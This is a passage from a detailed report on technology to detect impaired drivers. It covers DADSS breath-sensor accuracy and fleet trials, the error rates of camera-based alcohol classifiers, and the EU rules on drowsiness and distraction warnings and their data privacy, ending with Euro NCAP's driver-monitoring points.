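| 3.0 | 53% | 5 cm |
| 3.1 | 15% | 10 cm |
| 3.2 | 25% | 40 cm |
| 3.3 | 7% | 40 cm |
| 4.0 (the passive design) | None | 60 cm |

About two-thirds of the evidence therefore comes from sensors that had to be within 10 centimetres of the mouth, and none comes from the design intended for private cars. The later sensors have better resolution, so the pooled result may understate their performance at short range. It provides little evidence of how well they measure alcohol when a driver is simply breathing.

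The sensors also tended to read too high. The researchers' fitted line converts a sensor reading of 0.080 into a predicted BAC of 0.074, and a reading of 0.150 into 0.130. They later scaled the readings from each sensor generation to match the average in blood. This brought the breath and blood curves closer together in the comparisons over time, but it did not inflate the correlation, which they had calculated from the original readings. They derived the correction from the same people whose curves it improved, whereas a car has to apply the right correction to someone it has never tested.

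The volunteers were healthy and had an average age of 29, with three-quarters under 32, so the results may not apply to older people or those with lung disease. The researchers excluded anyone with a substance use disorder, for good ethical reasons, but many repeat drunk drivers have one. The study collected a large number of readings, but each volunteer supplied about 130 on average, and repeated readings from one person reveal little about how much people differ.

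DADSS initiated and paid for the study, according to a preprint of the paper, and several of its authors work for KEA Technologies, the programme's main contractor. The data may still be sound, but an independent trial would be more useful now that a commercial design is close.

### Errors near the legal limit

A sensor's readings can correlate strongly with blood alcohol and still be wrong about who is over the limit. If a sensor read exactly 0.02 too high for everyone, the correlation would be perfect, yet a car set to stop drivers at 0.08 would stop one at 0.06. Correlations also tend to be higher when the people tested have a wide range of alcohol levels, because 0.02 is easy to tell from 0.20. A car has to make the harder distinction between 0.07 and 0.08.

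In a modelling paper also titled *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)*, Allen, Campbell and colleagues used tests with drivers and passengers to estimate error rates for the Generation 3.3 sensor, which requires a puff of breath. They weighted the results by how common each BAC is on US roads. At a limit of 0.08, estimated sensitivity was 91.6 percent and specificity 99.93 percent. The sensor would therefore miss about one in 12 drivers over the limit and wrongly flag about one in 1,400 of those under it. The total number of false alarms would depend on how many trips people make nationwide.

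Most of the errors would involve drivers close to the limit. Allen and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical device that wrongly flags 10 percent of drivers at 0.07, but only 0.01 percent at 0.05 and almost nobody at zero. The device would be very unlikely to miss a driver at 0.15 through measurement error, so the missed drivers are less worrying than the overall sensitivity alone would indicate.

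The same example shows how far the technology was from its specification. Wrongly flagging 10 percent of drivers at 0.07 implies a standard deviation of about 0.008, more than 25 times the permitted 0.0003. The hypothetical device would have a higher overall sensitivity and specificity than Generation 3.3, so the real sensor's readings probably varied at least as much. The comparison is slightly unfair because the specification applies to the device alone, while tests on people include differences in how they breathe, although those differences would also exist in every car.

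These calculations cover only random measurement errors, not broken sensors or substances that resemble or contain alcohol. In tests with vehicle fleets, monk fruit sweetener and certain vape cartridges set off the sensor, according to Rob Strassburger, the head of ACTS. The team has also tested mouthwash, hand sanitiser and disinfectant wipes. Hand sanitiser is particularly difficult because it often contains ethanol, so the sensor may correctly detect alcohol when the driver is sober.

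In 2025 Strassburger told the Detroit News that the breath system was 99.9997 percent accurate. That figure matches the six-sigma target and implies far fewer errors than Allen and colleagues calculated. It cannot be the share of drunk drivers the system catches, because Strassburger also projected that the system would cut drunk-driving deaths by only about 70 percent. He explained that the team had set the sensor to minimise false positives.

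### Trials on the road

The programme also tests its breath sensors in moving cars. In one set of tests, begun in June 2019, volunteers who have been drinking ride as passengers through New England, breathing towards the sensors and into a conventional tester for comparison. By the time Zaouk and colleagues reported, 67 people had provided 94,211 sensor readings. The cars recorded temperatures from −9.5 to 53.5 °C. NHTSA's *In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Research* (2020) also describes interference from mobile phones, which could affect the alcohol readings. The engineers wrapped the sensors in copper to block the interference and redesigned the next generation.

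James River Transportation in Virginia has had sensors in its passenger vehicles since 2018. When drivers start work, they breathe towards sensors in the door and on the steering column, then blow into a commercial interlock as a check. By late 2022 the vehicles had covered 97,746 miles and collected 142,388 breath samples. In about a quarter of the surveys from the first two months, drivers reported difficulties, such as not breathing out hard enough or not understanding the indicator lights. These problems became much less common with practice, but people driving a rental or borrowed car may not get that practice. Some drivers also found that the equipment interfered with their satellite navigation, radio or keyless entry, and the engineers added shielding.

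The haulage company Schneider National has tested the Generation 3.3 sensor in its trucks. To limit false alarms, the system notifies the driver and asks for more breaths only when two sensors both read above 0.025. It alerts the company only if those breaths are also too high. Some drivers were too short to see a mirror over the dashboard unit, so the engineers had to split up the unit and move the parts. Maryland has put sensors in state-owned vehicles, which collected 58,305 samples in the 2022 fiscal year. Strassburger says fleets in Connecticut and Washington have also taken part.

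These fleet trials are good evidence that the hardware can survive daily use, and they exposed faults that laboratory tests would have missed. They are weaker evidence that the sensor detects drunk drivers, because professional drivers who know about the test will rarely arrive drunk. Most of them also breathed towards the sensor deliberately, whereas a passive system has to work when drivers breathe normally.

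### A delayed passive sensor

Generation 3.3, which ACTS released in December 2021, is the only version that carmakers and suppliers have been able to license for commercial use. It suits employers with a zero-tolerance policy. The driver gives a short puff from about 5 to 8 centimetres away, as if blowing out a candle, and the device shows a pass or a fail. The usual threshold is 0.02, though a company can raise it to 0.04.

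The passive Generation 4 sensor is behind schedule. In 2020 Senseair expected it to be ready for mass production in 2024, and in 2022 NHTSA still expected the design to be finished by the end of 2024. DADSS now expects to have a commercially ready design in late 2026 or early 2027, which it will license to any qualified manufacturer. Companies can already test an earlier prototype, but they cannot sell it. ACTS must first complete validation tests on the final version.

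In early 2026, a large parts supplier assessed whether factories could mass-produce the sensor. It found a credible path to production and no shortage of components. Strassburger has estimated the cost at $200 to $250 per car and expects it to fall as production grows.

The touch sensor has no completion date. ACTS suspended work on it in April 2025 after long funding delays and spent the remaining money on the breath sensor. A consortium led by another large supplier independently validated the touch method that year, but the device still needs to become smaller, cheaper and more durable. ACTS is looking for a partner to finish it, but Strassburger says finding one is difficult while carmakers face tariffs and Chinese competition.

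NHTSA estimated that fitting a finished DADSS sensor into a product and testing it would take at least 18 to 24 months. If licensing begins in early 2027, the first private cars with a passive breath sensor are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2028.

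## Cameras that infer drunkenness from the eyes and the driving

DADSS would put a new sensor in every car, but many new cars already have a camera aimed at the driver's face to detect drowsiness and distraction. If software could recognise drunkenness in the same images, carmakers could add the function cheaply, with no alcohol sensor to maintain. It would also work throughout the journey, so it could detect a driver whose BAC rises on the way.

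The drawback is that a camera doesn't measure alcohol, only changes in behaviour that can have other causes.

### From a face image to an alarm

An infrared lamp lights the driver's face without dazzling anyone, so the camera can work in the dark. Software locates the face in each image, then the eyes and pupils, and works out where the driver is looking and whether the eyelids are open. It divides eye movements into fixations, in which the gaze rests on one point, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. Alcohol slows visual processing, so a drunk driver's fixations last longer. Saccades become fewer and cover less distance, and the driver scans the surroundings less.

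The car's own data can add to this evidence. Existing sensors record steering, pedal movements and speed, and some cars can also measure how much they weave within the lane.

A single long blink proves little, so the software summarises a stretch of driving, often about a minute. For each stretch it calculates features, such as the average length of a fixation, the spread of the gaze, the duration of blinks and the variability of the steering. A classifier then combines the features into one score. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, uses this formula:

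Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is a feature and each *w* is a weight, which engineers estimate from recordings of people driving sober and drunk. If long fixations are more common in the drunk recordings, the feature that measures them tends to get a positive weight, so long fixations push the score towards 1. The engineers also choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which the system classifies the driver as drunk.

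### Tests in a simulator and on a track

The first rigorous test of this approach took place in Bern in 2021. *Leveraging driver vehicle and environment interaction* (Koch, Maritsch and colleagues, 2023) describes how 30 healthy volunteers drove a simulator for half an hour sober, half an hour at an average BAC of 0.062, and half an hour at 0.027 as the alcohol wore off. An infrared eye tracker below the screen recorded their gaze and head movements. The researchers trained a classifier on 29 volunteers, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone.

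Koch and colleagues reported their results mainly as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen drunk sample higher than a randomly chosen sober one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their classifier achieved 0.88 for detecting any alcohol and 0.79 for detecting a BAC above 0.05, the limit that the World Health Organization recommends.

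In 2023 the same research group repeated the experiment on a closed Swiss test track in a real car, a Volkswagen Touran with a near-production camera on the steering column (Deuber, Langer and colleagues, 2025, *Moving Beyond the Simulator*). A driving instructor sat beside the driver with a second set of pedals. Of the 54 participants, 31 drank vodka and orange juice, 12 drank a placebo and 11 knew they were sober. The table compares the AUROCs for the people who drank alcohol in each study.

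| Data used | Any alcohol, simulator | Any alcohol, real car | Above 0.05, simulator | Above 0.05, real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Vehicle only | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The camera was less effective in the real car, probably in part because the equipment was less precise. The researchers had calibrated the simulator's eye tracker for each participant, a step a carmaker can't expect every driver to go through. Vehicle data made up for some of the loss.

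The order of the drives may have inflated the results for detecting any alcohol. Participants in both studies drove sober first, so a classifier could partly be detecting that a driver had become more tired or more familiar with the route. The control groups on the test track also drove three times, but without alcohol. When the researchers added these drives to the training data, the AUROC for any alcohol fell from 0.84 to 0.80, while the figure for a BAC above 0.05 stayed at 0.80. The simulator study had no control group, so its 0.88 may be too high for the same reason.

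A university laboratory sponsored by Bosch, which makes driver monitoring cameras, funded both studies. The researchers say Bosch did not influence the results, and they have published their code.

### Why a good AUROC still allows many errors

An AUROC of 0.80 summarises performance over every possible threshold, so it doesn't mean the system is right about 80 percent of drivers. A car has to use a single threshold. This table shows how often each classifier labelled the driver as above 0.05 when the researchers set the threshold at 0.5.

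| Driver's true state | Flagged in the simulator | Flagged on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | 18% | 16% |
| Some alcohol, below 0.05 | 40% | 36% |
| Above 0.05 | 64% | 64% |

If a car made one such judgement per trip, and 20 of 1,000 drivers were above 0.05 and the rest sober, the track system would correctly flag about 13 drivers and wrongly flag about 157. Only 8 percent of its alarms would be correct. It would flag about one sober driver in six, far more than the estimated one in 1,400 drivers under the limit for the DADSS breath sensor that requires a puff. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different BAC limits.

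Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system already misses more than a third of drivers above 0.05. Deuber and colleagues regard stopping the car as a last resort that needs "further refinement given the current FP [false positive] rates". They suggest gentler responses, such as a warning or earlier automatic braking when a collision is likely. A sober driver might hardly notice that the car was set to brake earlier.

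The percentages in the table also apply to single minutes of driving, and a real system would make a new judgement every second. If the errors in successive minutes were independent, a 16 percent error rate would produce at least one false alarm on 83 percent of ten-minute sober drives. But the errors probably cluster, so some sober drivers would set off the alarm repeatedly and others hardly ever.

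Combining judgements over a longer period improves detection. When Koch and colleagues took a majority vote over 150 overlapping one-minute windows, covering about three and a half minutes of driving, the AUROC for a BAC above 0.05 rose from 0.79 to 0.85. Voting removes brief errors, such as those caused by an unusual junction, but it cannot prevent false alarms for a sober driver whose eyes always resemble a drunk driver's.

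The AUROC figures in both studies don't reflect this problem, because the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each driver and then averaged the results. The average measures how well the software ranks a person's drunk driving above the same person's sober driving. A car with one threshold for everyone has a harder task, because one driver's sober score may be higher than another's drunk score.

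Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since a car at 50 km/h travels 1.25 kilometres in 90 seconds. A carmaker could instead ask drivers to follow a moving dot with their eyes before setting off, but the test would no longer be passive.

### Drivers the software has never seen

Software can do well in tests by recognising individual drivers rather than the effects of alcohol. The Swiss researchers guarded against this by testing each person with a classifier trained only on others, but many other studies did not. Koch and colleagues cite an older NHTSA simulator study that detected a BAC above 0.08 from driving behaviour with an AUROC of 0.77, but its researchers had trained and tested the system on the same drivers.

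An experiment by Toyota and the University of California San Diego shows how misleading this can be. The researchers planned to combine ordinary cameras, a thermal camera, microphones and chemical sensors in a driving simulator. *Vision-Based Analysis of Driver Activity and Driving Performance* (Greer, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports on thermal images from the first four participants. Alcohol widens blood vessels in the face, changing the heat pattern on the skin. The software had to assign each image to one of five BAC ranges.

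When the training data included all four people, the software classified 98.7 percent of the test images correctly. When tested on a person missing from the training data, it was 16 percent accurate after training on one person, 61 percent after two and 93 percent after three. Random guessing among five ranges would be correct about 20 percent of the time. The rise suggests that more training data helps, but each test used a different person, and the last may have been easier to classify. The researchers warned against treating the results as evidence that thermal cameras can measure BAC.

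An Australian team tried ordinary colour video, which would need less specialised equipment. They filmed 60 people in a simulator at three alcohol levels. *Estimating Blood Alcohol Level Through Facial Features for Driver Impairment* (Keshtkaran, von Berg and colleagues, 2024) reports 75 percent accuracy in detecting impairment at BACs as low as 0.05. We can't tell from this figure alone how many sober drivers the system would wrongly flag. Colour cameras also need visible light, which is a serious limitation because so much drunk driving happens at night.

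More recent work has tested whether software trained on one kind of road works on another. In *Detection of Alcohol-Impaired Driving using Eye-Tracking and Vehicle Data via Machine Learning*, Miller, Chestovich and colleagues analysed 153 simulated drives by 36 people on a straight rural road. On that road, eye and vehicle data together gave the best results. When the software was applied without retraining to dark, curving roads and to gravel, the eye data remained more useful, because steering depends heavily on the road. However, the researchers divided the recordings by drive rather than by driver, so the training data could include other drives by the person being tested. This may make the results look better than they would be for new drivers.

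Vehicle data are also less useful when driver assistance is on, but Halin and colleagues consider signals from the driver's body and behaviour still reliable. That favours cameras, provided the software can identify the cause of the behaviour.

### Drunk, tired or ill

*The relationship of measures of eye behavior and driving performance* (Brown, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) reports an IIHS-funded experiment at the University of Iowa that used a production-type camera from Seeing Machines, an Australian supplier of driver monitoring systems. The researchers gave 36 people alcohol and tested them in a night-driving simulator as their breath alcohol fell. The table shows the values their statistical models predict at each breath alcohol level. Lane weaving is the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane.

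| Target alcohol level | Lane weaving (cm) | Blinks per minute | Eye opening (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 30.0 | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| 0.055 | 40.7 | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| 0.070 | 41.3 | 17.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.085 | 41.0 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.100 | 39.5 | 14.2 | 8.9 |

Drivers weaved more and had narrower eyes in every drinking condition than when sober, so the camera was detecting real effects. But neither effect grew steadily with the amount of alcohol. Drivers weaved slightly more at a blood alcohol level of 0.055 than at 0.100.

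Tiredness may explain this. Everyone drove at 0.100 first and at 0.055 last, after hours in the laboratory and several long drives in simulated darkness. Drowsiness narrows the eyes and tends to increase blinking, whereas drivers at the highest alcohol level blinked less. By the last drive, the two effects could have cancelled out. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that drowsiness may have affected their results, as do Miller and colleagues.

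The camera's summary measures were also least useful near the US legal limit. Brown and colleagues report Somers' D values that convert to an AUROC of about 0.76 for any alcohol, 0.73 for levels above 0.05 and 0.63 for levels above 0.08. They conclude that these measures alone are not accurate enough to identify drunk drivers. Their analysis did not use the detailed sequence of eye movements or any steering data, both of which might improve accuracy.

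Neither a drunk driver nor a drowsy one should be on the road, but the car needs to tell them apart because the right response differs. A drowsy driver may benefit from a short sleep, while someone with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 needs many hours to become sober. Telling a tired shift worker that they appear drunk is also insulting, and could do much more harm if the car passes the result to an employer or the police.

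Illness is a more serious complication. Koch and colleagues cite research that used similar methods to detect low blood sugar in drivers with diabetes. A classifier trained only to choose between "sober" and "drunk" may label a driver with low blood sugar as drunk when they urgently need sugar, or as sober when they are unfit to drive.

Engineers can reduce this problem by training software on several kinds of impairment. In *A Simulator Dataset to Support the Study of Impaired Driving*, Gideon, Tamura and colleagues (2025) released data from 23.7 hours of simulated city driving by 52 people, covering both alcohol and cognitive distraction (thinking about something other than driving). Researchers can use such data to test whether a system can distinguish the two. They would also need recordings of people who are both drunk and tired, because many drunk drivers are driving home late at night.

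### Comparing drivers with themselves

People differ so much in how they blink, look around and steer that a universal threshold works badly for many of them. A car could instead record how a driver normally behaves and look for departures from that. The software would then no longer classify someone with naturally narrow eyes as always drowsy or drunk.

Brown and colleagues found some support for this idea. Their general model explained 36 percent of the variation in lane weaving, while one that also accounted for the individual driver and the stretch of road explained 56 percent. Differences between drivers clearly matter, but part of the improvement came from accounting for the road, and the model predicted weaving rather than alcohol.

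A personal baseline is useful only if the driver was sober when the car recorded it. If someone drinks every evening and then drives home, the system could record their drunken driving as normal. Rental and shared cars would need a new baseline for each user, and an existing baseline could become misleading after eye surgery or a change in medication. Some of these problems are manageable. For instance, the car could require a breath test during the first few drives, though drivers might resent it.

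Personalisation also requires the car to recognise its drivers and store information about their behaviour. Deuber and colleagues avoided individual thresholds for privacy reasons. Their system needs only the last 60 seconds of data and can do all its processing inside the car. Carmakers would have to weigh more accurate results for unusual drivers against collecting more data about everyone.

### Eyes and conditions outside the tests

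Drivers with eye or neurological conditions may have the most to gain from a personal baseline. Koch and colleagues expect gaze tracking to fail for people with strabismus, in which the eyes point in different directions, or nystagmus, in which they move involuntarily. Alcohol can cause nystagmus, but so can multiple sclerosis and some medicines. A person with long-standing nystagmus may be fit to drive but show a classic sign of drunkenness on every trip.

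The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers screened out many people with health problems. Alcohol can be dangerous for people who are ill or taking medication, but researchers could safely measure false alarms by recording them while they drive sober. Koch and colleagues recommend collecting data from sober drivers on ordinary roads before anyone sells their system. Those drivers should include people with these conditions.

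Age may cause errors too. Older people process visual information more slowly, and new drivers scan the road less effectively, so both may resemble drunk drivers in some respects. The oldest volunteer in the Bern simulator was 59. If the software wrongly flags many people over 75, some of them could find their cars unusable, and a low average error rate could hide the problem.

Eye trackers can also vary in accuracy between ethnic groups, according to research that Deuber and colleagues cite. They did not record their own participants' ethnicity, so they could not check for this. Brown and colleagues recorded skin tone, but only four of their 36 participants were in the two darkest of the six categories, which is too few to estimate error rates for that group.

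Glasses and lighting are easier to test. Infrared light passes through many sunglasses and makes the camera less dependent on daylight. Koch and colleagues say infrared cameras work reliably at night and through sunglasses, but their experiment tested neither condition. The study by Deuber and colleagues included heavy rain and changing sunlight, but no night driving. Before a car restricts anyone, its makers should measure how often the camera loses track of the eyes in low sun, through reflective lenses and in the dark.

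The system could decline to judge when the image is poor. Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, using a system that detects high demands on the driver rather than alcohol. It combines a camera with measurements of heart rate and skin conductance. The system wrongly classified 17 percent of high-demand cases as low-demand when it had to judge every case, and about 5 percent when it could abstain.

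When the system abstains from classifying a driver, however, it issues a warning or takes another precaution. The researchers also found that settings chosen on one set of data did not always work for the groups on which the system performed worst. A car could constantly abstain and warn a driver whose eyes are hard to track, even if it never classifies them as impaired.

### Drugs other than alcohol

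A camera system may need separate training data for each drug. Miller, Carlton and Brown studied vehicle signals from drivers who had taken cannabis in *Detecting Impaired Driving*. They concluded that designers need to consider both the driving environment and the source of the impairment when choosing signals.

*Tracing Methamphetamine abuse in under-treatment drivers* (Salmanzadeh, Mortezapour and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to draw conclusions from small studies. It compared 12 men in treatment for drug dependence with 12 healthy men in a basic driving simulator. The men in treatment were taking opium tincture, a medicine used to reduce dependence gradually. They had used methamphetamine and opium, and some had also used heroin.

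The best classifier distinguished the healthy men from the six who had been in treatment for less than 60 days with a sensitivity of 73 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. The specificity comes from repeatedly dividing the same 18 men into training and test groups, so it is a poor guide to how many false alarms there would be among thousands of other drivers.

The classifier used only how much the driver's left elbow moved, as measured by a depth-sensing camera, and no eye data. Men early in treatment moved their eyes faster than the healthy men, while those further into treatment moved them more slowly. A system that flagged only unusually fast eye movements would therefore miss the men further into treatment.

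Salmanzadeh and colleagues tested people in early treatment for methamphetamine use, not people intoxicated with the drug. The signs their classifier detected may come from withdrawal, the medicine or earlier drug use, none of which proves that a person can't drive safely. They suggest that cars could share risk information with highway police, subject to legal authorisation and privacy safeguards. This could discourage people from seeking treatment, since the classifier has learned to recognise treated patients.

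### From research to production cars

Regulators and suppliers are interested in cameras. In January 2024 NHTSA published an advance notice, an early step towards a regulation, on impaired-driving technology. According to Brown and colleagues, the notice strongly emphasised the promise of driver monitoring systems for detecting alcohol, drowsiness and distraction. Their experiment, published in 2025, gives reason for caution about using these systems to detect alcohol.

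Smart Eye (2025), a Swedish supplier, advertises real-time alcohol detection as an addition to its driver monitoring system, with automated alerts and monitoring for vehicle fleets. The CES technology show named the product an Innovation Awards honoree for 2026, but the award is not evidence of how often the system flags sober drivers, especially tired ones. Fleet managers should ask for those figures before they use an alert to discipline anyone.

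Volvo promised in 2019 to install cameras that would let its cars intervene when a driver was drunk or distracted. Deuber and colleagues list Volvo among the carmakers that now install driver monitoring cameras similar to the one in their experiment. The harder part is developing software that identifies drunk drivers without disrupting too many sober ones, which nobody has yet demonstrated in ordinary traffic.

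It may be more realistic to combine a camera with a breath sensor. The car could request a breath sample if the camera detected signs of impairment, and restrict the driver only if the sample also indicated too much alcohol. If the errors of the Swiss track system and the DADSS puff sensor were independent, and ignoring their different BAC limits, this combination would wrongly restrict about one sober driver in 8,750. But it would detect only about 59 percent of drunk drivers, and drivers impaired by other drugs or lack of sleep would pass the breath test.

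## The European rules on drowsiness and distraction warnings

The European Union already requires new cars to monitor their drivers, but the cars only have to warn them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which also introduced the interlock interface, requires two systems. A drowsiness and attention warning estimates how alert the driver is, mainly from steering and lane position. An advanced distraction warning alerts drivers who look down for too long. The drowsiness warning became compulsory in every new vehicle on 7 July 2024 and the distraction warning on 7 July 2026, as Rezaei and Azarmi note in *Driver-Net* (2025).

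Neither system has to detect alcohol. A drunk driver who weaves might set off the drowsiness warning, but the car would probably only suggest a break.

### Judging drowsiness from the steering

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the technical rules for the drowsiness warning. It uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car must warn a driver at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7, when the driver is sleepy but can stay awake without effort.

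The software has to infer this level from the driving. Drowsy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and their position in the lane varies more. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, many systems rely mainly on steering, often combined with journey time and time of day. Carmakers can add other measurements, including signals from the driver's body.

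The system must switch on above 70 km/h and then work between 65 and 130 km/h, by day and night. It must start monitoring within five minutes. It must work at least on multi-lane roads with visible lane markings. The Commission left out town driving because steering there changes too often to reveal much about the driver's state, and because drowsiness mostly sets in on long drives at a constant speed. A driver who falls asleep on a 60 km/h road may therefore get no warning.

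ADAC, the German motoring club, argues that cars need sensors that measure the driver's state directly, because lane-keeping assistance hides the drifting that the software looks for.

### Passing the drowsiness test

Carmakers test their own systems on at least ten people who did not help to develop them. The tests can take place in a simulator or on a real road with a safety backup, such as a second driver with their own pedals. Participants rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. If a participant gives a rating of 8 without having received a warning, that normally counts as a missed drowsy episode.

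The carmaker calculates the system's sensitivity for each participant, then takes the average, which must be above 40 percent in a simulator or 35 percent on an open road. If ten people each had one drowsy episode on the road, the system could pass by detecting four of the ten episodes.

Alternatively, the carmaker can show statistically that sensitivity is above 20 percent for 95 percent of participants, or above 17.5 percent on an open road. The Commission prefers this option because it guards against a system that works well for some people but barely for others. It set the requirements at a level it considered attainable, citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies".

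The regulation sets no numerical limit on false warnings. Carmakers must design the system to avoid or minimise errors, but the pass mark is based only on sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes the system detects. A system that sounded every few minutes, whatever the driver's state, would achieve a sensitivity of 100 percent.

Even a system that warned much less often could give more false warnings than correct ones. If people are drowsy during 1.57 percent of driving, as the US camera study estimated, they would be drowsy in about 16 of every 1,000 five-minute stretches. A system with 40 percent sensitivity would detect about six of those. If it warned in 1 percent of the other 984 stretches, it would give about ten false warnings.

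An approval authority's technical experts review the carmaker's results and may inspect the raw data. They also run at least one test the carmaker proposed. The system passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the experts can repeat a failed run twice.

### How long a driver can look down

The distraction warning depends on where the driver is looking, so in practice it needs a camera. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), which became part of Regulation 2023/2590, define a warning zone that starts 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. The zone includes the driver's lap, the footwells and usually much of the centre console, but excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree border around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. Carmakers can enlarge the zone.

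At 50 km/h or more, the car must give a warning once the driver has looked into this zone for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Carmakers can add 1.5 seconds to either limit for declared conditions that make the driver's gaze harder to measure. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it may intensify until the driver looks up.

The table shows how far a car travels before the latest permitted warning if the driver looks down at a phone in their lap.

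| | 30 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per second | 8.3 m | 27.8 m |
| Normal time limit | 6 s | 3.5 s |
| Distance before the warning | 50 m | 97 m |
| Distance with the extra 1.5 seconds | 63 m | 139 m |

NHTSA estimates that reading or sending a text takes a driver's eyes off the road for five seconds. A driver at 30 km/h would travel 42 metres in that time and could finish without any warning. At 100 km/h, the warning would come after 97 metres, and a driver who ignored it to finish the message would travel another 42 metres without looking at the road.

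These limits apply to one continuous look. An eye movement lasting a few hundredths of a second does not restart the count, but a proper look at the road does. Someone who keeps looking down for three seconds and up for one could read a long message without triggering a warning. A phone held up in front of the windscreen is also outside the compulsory zone. The EU allows carmakers to add warnings for both habits but does not require them to.

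The approval test for this system is a spot check with at least one test driver. By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask, beard or moustache. The driver looks at up to 14 kinds of places in the cabin, such as each knee, the glovebox and the central screen, once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. The car has an extra half-second to respond, to allow for measurement error. If the car fails to warn the driver, the testers try the same place up to twice more, and the whole system fails if the car misses it all three times.

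This test is more demanding than the one for drowsiness, partly because testers can ask a person to look at a glovebox but not to become sleepy. It does not measure false alarms in ordinary driving, though. Carmakers must design the system to minimise them and submit evidence from repeated tests with people who represent European drivers, but the rules again set no maximum rate.

### Keeping the data in the car

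The European Parliament and Council regulation requires both systems to operate as a closed loop, using data only for their intended purpose and deleting it immediately after processing. Nobody may ever make the data available to third parties, so an insurer, for example, cannot lawfully obtain a log from these systems of how often a customer looked drowsy.

The systems must also work without biometric identification. The distraction rules allow a camera to film the driver's face but forbid the system from using the images to identify the driver. This protects privacy but makes it difficult to keep a baseline for each driver. The car can still adapt during a journey, and the distraction system has up to a minute of driving to calibrate itself.

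It is less clear how well authorities will enforce the closed-loop rule. Technical experts must confirm that the distraction system meets all the requirements, including those on data, but the spot check tests only the warnings. The documents that carmakers must submit need not describe where the data goes.

Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026) reports complaints from privacy advocates that no independent audit exists. It also repeats a report by the Belgian broadcaster VRT that Volvo acknowledged processing driver-monitoring data on external cloud servers. If the report is accurate and covers the compulsory systems, this processing is hard to reconcile with a closed loop. However, ntv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) describes German data protection experts as satisfied with the rules.

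### Annoyance and the off switch

Drivers cannot switch off the drowsiness system, but carmakers may let them turn off its warnings. Carmakers must let drivers turn off the distraction system's warnings, the whole system or both. Both kinds of warning return when the driver next starts the car, although a carmaker may keep the drowsiness warnings off until the driver has opened the door or the car has been off for up to 15 minutes. Someone who dislikes the warnings therefore has to turn them off on almost every trip.

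Reviewers have complained about both false alarms and correct but unwelcome warnings. Some told Carscoops that cars mistook normal blinking and head movements for drowsiness and then repeatedly prompted them to take a break. ntv reports that testers found the beeping annoying. Reviewers drive many unfamiliar cars and it is their job to notice irritations, so owners may react differently. Some may get used to the warnings, while others may turn them off or ignore them.

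There appear to be no published figures yet on how many drivers mute the compulsory warnings, or on whether the warnings make people look up sooner or stop to rest. The approval tests do not measure these effects either. The European Commission recommends that carmakers mute the drowsiness warning during testing, because it could wake the participants and spoil the measurements. This is sensible for measuring detection, but it means a system can gain approval without any evidence that its warnings help.

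Crash data may eventually provide an answer. TRL notes that the distraction rule applied to new types of vehicle from July 2024 and to all new vehicles two years later. Carmakers could therefore sell cars with and without the system during those two years, and researchers could compare the crash rates of the two groups. Researchers would have to allow for other differences, since newer models also tend to have better brakes and crash protection.

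The Commission must report by 7 July 2027 on whether the law's safety systems work as intended, how common they are and how convenient people find them. The law specifically requires it to examine the error rate of speed-limit assistance in real driving, but not that of drowsiness and distraction warnings. The report would be much more useful if it covered their false alarms and how often drivers turn them off.

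Other countries may adopt similar rules before those results are available. In March 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations discussed draft rules on both kinds of warning, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The draft on distraction is based on the EU regulation.

### Extra points from Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP tests new cars and gives them safety ratings of up to five stars. Carmakers can sell a car without meeting its criteria, but a poor rating can put buyers off. Euro NCAP's drowsiness and distraction category used to be worth two points, according to Auto Express. Driver monitoring has been worth 25 points since January 2026.

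Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) divides these points between warnings and interventions. The table shows the total points available for each driver state.

| Driver state | Warning | Intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away from the road | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Repeated short glances away | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Phone use | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Drowsiness | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
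| Impairment unrelated to fatigue, such as alcohol or drugs | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Microsleep (eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Sleep (eyes closed for 3 seconds or more) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **17.5** | **25** |

A car that only warned its driver, as EU law requires, could earn at most 7.5 points, or 30 percent of the total.

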